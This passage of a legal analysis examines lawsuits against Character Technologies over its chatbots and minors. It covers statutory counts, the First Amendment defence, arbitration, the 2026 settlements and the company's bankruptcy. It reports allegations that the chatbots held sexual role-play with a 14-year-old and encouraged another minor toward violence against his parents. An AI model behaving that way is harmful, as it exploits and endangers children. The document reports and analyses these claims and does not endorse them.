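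The same exchanges supported the sexual abuse claim but not the emotional distress claim, mostly because the two claims treat physical contact in opposite ways. Subsection (5)(a) applies specifically to acts without contact, so it could at least cover a conversation on a phone. The lack of contact counted heavily against Garcia's claim for emotional distress. The statute also protects the child who sees the act, whereas the judge read the emotional distress claim as belonging to the mother, who had not seen it. The rest of the difference came from the quality of the argument, since the judge had precedents on outrageous conduct but nobody had given her any on simulation.

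### Similar counts in the other suits

Two months after Garcia, the Texas families pleaded nearly the same count in *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024), again with Character Technologies as the only defendant. The count has almost the same title and repeats most of her paragraphs, including the allegation that the company knowingly designed a sexualized product. But it cites no statute and refers only to laws on harmful communications with minors and sexual solicitation. This is a weakness because a court can't examine the elements of an unidentified law.

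The complaint's introduction describes a broader claim. In the introduction, the Texas lawyers say they also assert negligence per se against Google, and that the claim also rests on laws unrelated to sexual abuse, including, for J.F., laws against inciting a minor to violence. The count itself includes none of this. The lawyers would probably have had to fix the mismatch if the company had challenged it.

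The Texas families were better placed than Garcia to claim emotional distress. J.F. and B.R. are alive, and their parents sued on their behalf for what the children themselves had suffered, so it would not have mattered that the parents were absent from the conversations, although the lack of physical contact might have mattered. *A.F. v. Character Technologies* also states that no other cause of action would provide a remedy for this distress, which is hard to reconcile with the seven counts before it. No court ruled on either Texas claim.

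It is less clear whether the Colorado and New York suits included a separate count of this kind. One of the three September 2025 complaints, quoted by Bloomberg Law, alleges that programmers designed the app "in a manner that would abuse and molest children". This is the same accusation of knowing design, but it could equally support a design defect claim, and the quoted passage cites no criminal law. Lawyers in either state would have needed a local statute, since Florida's sets no standard there. No judge in those cases decided the question.

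B.R.'s case might have been the best test of the theory, because the main injury her family alleges closely matches the harm that child protection laws are meant to prevent. Her lawyers would still have had to choose a statute and show that a company can violate it through a chatbot.

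## Free speech, arbitration and how the cases ended

Character Technologies argued that a chatbot's replies are speech and that users have a First Amendment right to receive them. This defense could have defeated all the families' claims, including the count based on the sexual abuse of a minor. The judge in Garcia's case did not decide whether the replies are speech.

### The company's argument

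In *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025), Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, described the motion to dismiss soon after the company filed it. The company argued that the First Amendment presumptively protects expressive content from injury claims unless the content falls into an unprotected category such as incitement or obscenity. It added that courts had regularly dismissed such claims against media and technology companies, even over a minor's suicide.

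The company relied on its users' right to receive speech. Calvert points out that this lets a court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking. It also meant the company did not have to claim the sexual messages to a 14-year-old as its own expression.

### The ruling, step by step

A litigant usually can't assert someone else's rights, but courts often make an exception for sellers. In the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Anne Conway cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men who could not buy its beer. She found that Character Technologies could likewise assert its users' rights, because Garcia wanted to restrict its distribution of the app.

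The company still had to show that the output was speech, and it relied mainly on analogies, comparing chatting with a character to interacting with a computer-controlled character in a video game or with other people on social media. The Supreme Court had protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) and social media companies' editorial choices in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Conway wanted to know how Character.AI resembled those media. In *Brown*, for example, the Court explained that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. She found that the company had not developed its comparisons or explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

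Garcia had proposed testing whether somebody intended to convey a message. Conway agreed with the company that this test is for conduct, such as burning a flag, but concluded that ordinary speech must be expressive too. She then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts supporting a particular position carries out a human choice. She doubted whether the same is true when a company asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides which ones qualify. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the AI tool's decisions, and said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was speech.

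She did not hold that the output was unprotected, so the company could have made the argument again with evidence of how its engineers shape the replies. Her caution is also hard to reconcile with the product ruling in the same order. That ruling treated Sewell's sexual conversations as content, which suggests she thought the chatbots' words expressed something.

### Sexual material and minors

Conway's free speech analysis does not mention Sewell's age or treat sexual messages separately, although both could have changed the result. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a shopkeeper's conviction for selling a 16-year-old sexual magazines that adults had a right to buy. Under the modern version of the *Ginsberg* rule, material can be obscene for minors if it appeals to their prurient interest, is patently offensive by adult standards of what is suitable for them, and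 lacks serious value for them. The *Paxton* decision on age checks also relies on this rule. But in *Brown*, the Court refused to extend it to violence and struck down a California ban on selling violent games to minors.

The company's free speech defense was therefore much stronger against some allegations than others. It could have cited *Brown* against the allegation that a chatbot encouraged J.F. to be violent toward his parents. Explicit role-play with a child would have been harder to defend, and the company's own motion recognized obscenity as an exception to free speech protection. The families of B.R., T.S. and A.W., whose main allegations were sexual, probably had the best answer to this defense.

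It would not have been a complete answer. In *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on showing films with nudity at drive-ins visible from the street, partly because not all nudity is obscene even for minors. A romantic scene may be lawful reading for a 14-year-old, so a court would have had to go through the logs and decide which exchanges were obscene for minors.

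*Ginsberg*, like *Paxton*, involved a statute that defined the forbidden material in advance. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh objects to letting juries set limits on creative works. He says creators should not have to worry that a jury will hold them liable for harmful behavior by a tiny fraction of their audience. Volokh was discussing emotional manipulation and suicide, but the concern also applies to sexual content close to the legal limit.

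Adults' rights could also have complicated the remedy. Calvert reports that Garcia wanted a court order to fundamentally change how the chatbots interact with users. Adults can legally receive much sexual material that minors cannot, so an order covering all users would have been hard to defend. An age check or a restricted version for minors would have avoided most of that problem.

### The critics and Bergman's reply

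After the ruling, Calvert argued in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that Conway had used the wrong precedent, because Barrett was discussing how platforms handle other people's posts, while Character.AI's model produces new words. Calvert also thought it odd to look for a human editorial choice when the rights at stake belonged to the users receiving the words. This second criticism is particularly strong because Conway had just held that the company could assert its users' rights.

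In a brief supporting an early appeal, FIRE (2025) argued more broadly that arranging words into an intelligible message is a clear example of speech, whichever tool produces it. It warned that if AI output had no First Amendment protection, the government could regulate what people learn from AI almost without limit.

Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, described the human choices behind a chatbot in more detail in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). People select the training data, label it, rate draft replies and decide which topics the chatbot should avoid. In one example, employees label images as sexual or nonsexual so that a system can block the sexual ones. The groups consider such judgments expressive even when mistaken.

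This example could have helped the company defend the missing filter. If blocking sexual material is an editorial choice, allowing it may be one too, and the First Amendment might then protect what Garcia calls a design defect. But making that argument would have required the company to accept more responsibility for what its chatbots wrote.

The groups also see a chatbot's output as partly the user's expression, since a prompt can steer the chatbot in ways the user doesn't notice. That fits the company's claim that Sewell wrote the most graphic messages himself. The groups' view may be a reason to protect what a child writes, but it is a weak reason to protect sexual replies from a company's model.

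Bergman replied in the Bloomberg Government article that chatbot output is not meant to communicate a person's thoughts. He called the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" and said developers set rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own". He also found it repugnant to suggest that minors have a constitutional right to undergo "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator".

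The reply fits Barrett's doubts well but does little to address the right to receive. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. But people had written that mail, so the case does not settle whether the right covers words without a human author.

Bergman's reply also complicates his clients' case. Garcia's sexual abuse count requires intent, which is harder to prove if the chatbot acted on its own. The product and negligence claims would survive, because a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous machine that acts unpredictably.

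Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bloomberg Government that if chatbot output had no free-speech protection, the government could require chatbots to recognize only two genders. This is a serious concern, but a court could accept it and still rule for a family over sexual role-play by holding that chatbot output is speech and then applying the existing exception for material that is obscene for minors. In the same article, the law professor Mary Anne Franks makes a similar point, that something can be both speech and sexual exploitation.

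### The attempted early appeal

A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss usually can't appeal until the case ends. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a federal court can allow an earlier appeal on a controlling and debatable legal issue if resolving it might significantly speed up the case. The company asked Conway for permission to appeal early.

FIRE argued in its brief that early rulings on new technology tend to last. It cited *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which a federal appeals court read Section 230 broadly and hundreds of other courts followed. Garcia's lawyers replied that the free speech questions might be important but did not justify an immediate appeal, according to the Mealey's litigation news report *Family* (2025). Conway declined to consider any outside briefs and denied four requests to file them, saying they would not help her decide whether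 to allow the appeal, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

In July 2025, Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) summarizes her reasons: the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that court would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations. FIRE had called the issue a pure question of law, but Conway's point about the facts was fair because whether a chatbot's output is expressive depends partly on how the company built it.

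The case might not have continued if the judge had ruled that the chatbot's output is speech, since the company argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. But that ruling would not have decided whether the First Amendment protects sexual messages to a minor or bars a claim about missing age checks. Her refusal to rule that way let the case proceed, but it also meant that no appeals court considered the defense before the parties settled.

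### Arbitration in Texas

In March 2025, Google and the two founders asked the court to send the Texas case to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. They argued that Character.AI's terms of service bound the parents even though the parents had not signed them, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). Judge Roy Payne granted the request in April. MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) describes a brief order that referred to reasons he had stated aloud and did not explain them in writing.

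In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), J.F.'s mother, A.F., said the defendants had warned her family that it would be stuck in appeals for years unless it agreed to arbitrate. When the family began an arbitration to void the contract, she said, the defendants refused to take part. She also said that Character.AI had compelled J.F. to give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of his treatment team. No court has made findings on these claims.

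One of the two Texas families then won a partial arbitration award and asked the court to lift the stay that had paused the lawsuit, according to Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay On Chatbot Negligence* (2025). The arbitrator had found that the arbitration clause did not cover one minor's claims. In October 2025, the court allowed that minor's strict liability and negligence claims to resume, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

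News reports on the ruling do not identify the minor whose claims resumed. It may or may not have been B.R., the one whose case centered on sexual content. A.F.'s testimony points somewhat toward J.F., because A.F.'s family had begun its arbitration by mid-September, but B.R.'s family could have done the same.

If the claims were B.R.'s, a Texas court might have had to decide whether sexual role-play alone was enough of an injury. J.F.'s broader case would not have raised that question so directly. The parties announced a settlement less than three months later.

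### The settlements

The settlements became public in January 2026. In a joint motion on January 6, the parties in Texas asked the court to pause the case and said their settlement would probably resolve similar cases, according to Mealey's. Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that a filing in Garcia's case the next day covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google.

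The Associated Press (2026) reported that the defendants had also agreed to settle the Colorado and New York suits. None of the filings disclosed the terms, and judges still had to approve the agreements. Courts often review settlements involving children to make sure they are fair to the child.

Conway dismissed Garcia's case that month but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In February the settlement was still pending and an Orlando law firm was claiming a share of the fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

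The January settlements included all three September 2025 suits. Levine (2026), in *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, counts five settled cases, which matches Garcia's suit, the Texas suit, the two Colorado suits and the New York suit. The Virginia suit over A.W. was not among them. The parties in the Texas suit hoped to resolve similar cases, which could have included the Virginia suit, but its outcome is unclear.

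An unofficial docket summary reports that a California probate court approved a settlement in July 2026. It also reports dismissals with prejudice in October, which would bar the plaintiffs from refiling the same claims. Both dates remain unconfirmed. The last confirmed status of the three September suits is an agreement to settle.

About a week after the settlements became public, Bergman's firm and Character.AI issued a joint statement. Levine reports that they promised to keep working together on youth safety, and that the company said it would press others in the industry to adopt similar standards.

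### The bankruptcy and the states' actions

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its business under court supervision, and pauses most lawsuits against the company. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

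If the company still owed the families money under the settlements, the families may have to seek it as creditors in the bankruptcy. Google and the founders also settled, so some or all of the money may have come from them, but the terms are confidential. If A.W.'s case was still pending, the bankruptcy would ordinarily have paused the claims against the company.

State officials have also acted separately from Bergman's cases. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office (2026) alleged in a January 2026 complaint that the company's ban on open-ended chat for minors applies only to users who report being under 18. In the bankruptcy, a coalition of states said the company had marketed the app as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*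 (2026) reported that 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data. It also noted allegations that the chatbots had encouraged inappropriate sexual conversations with minors. If those allegations are true, the data for sale could include children's sexual role-play.
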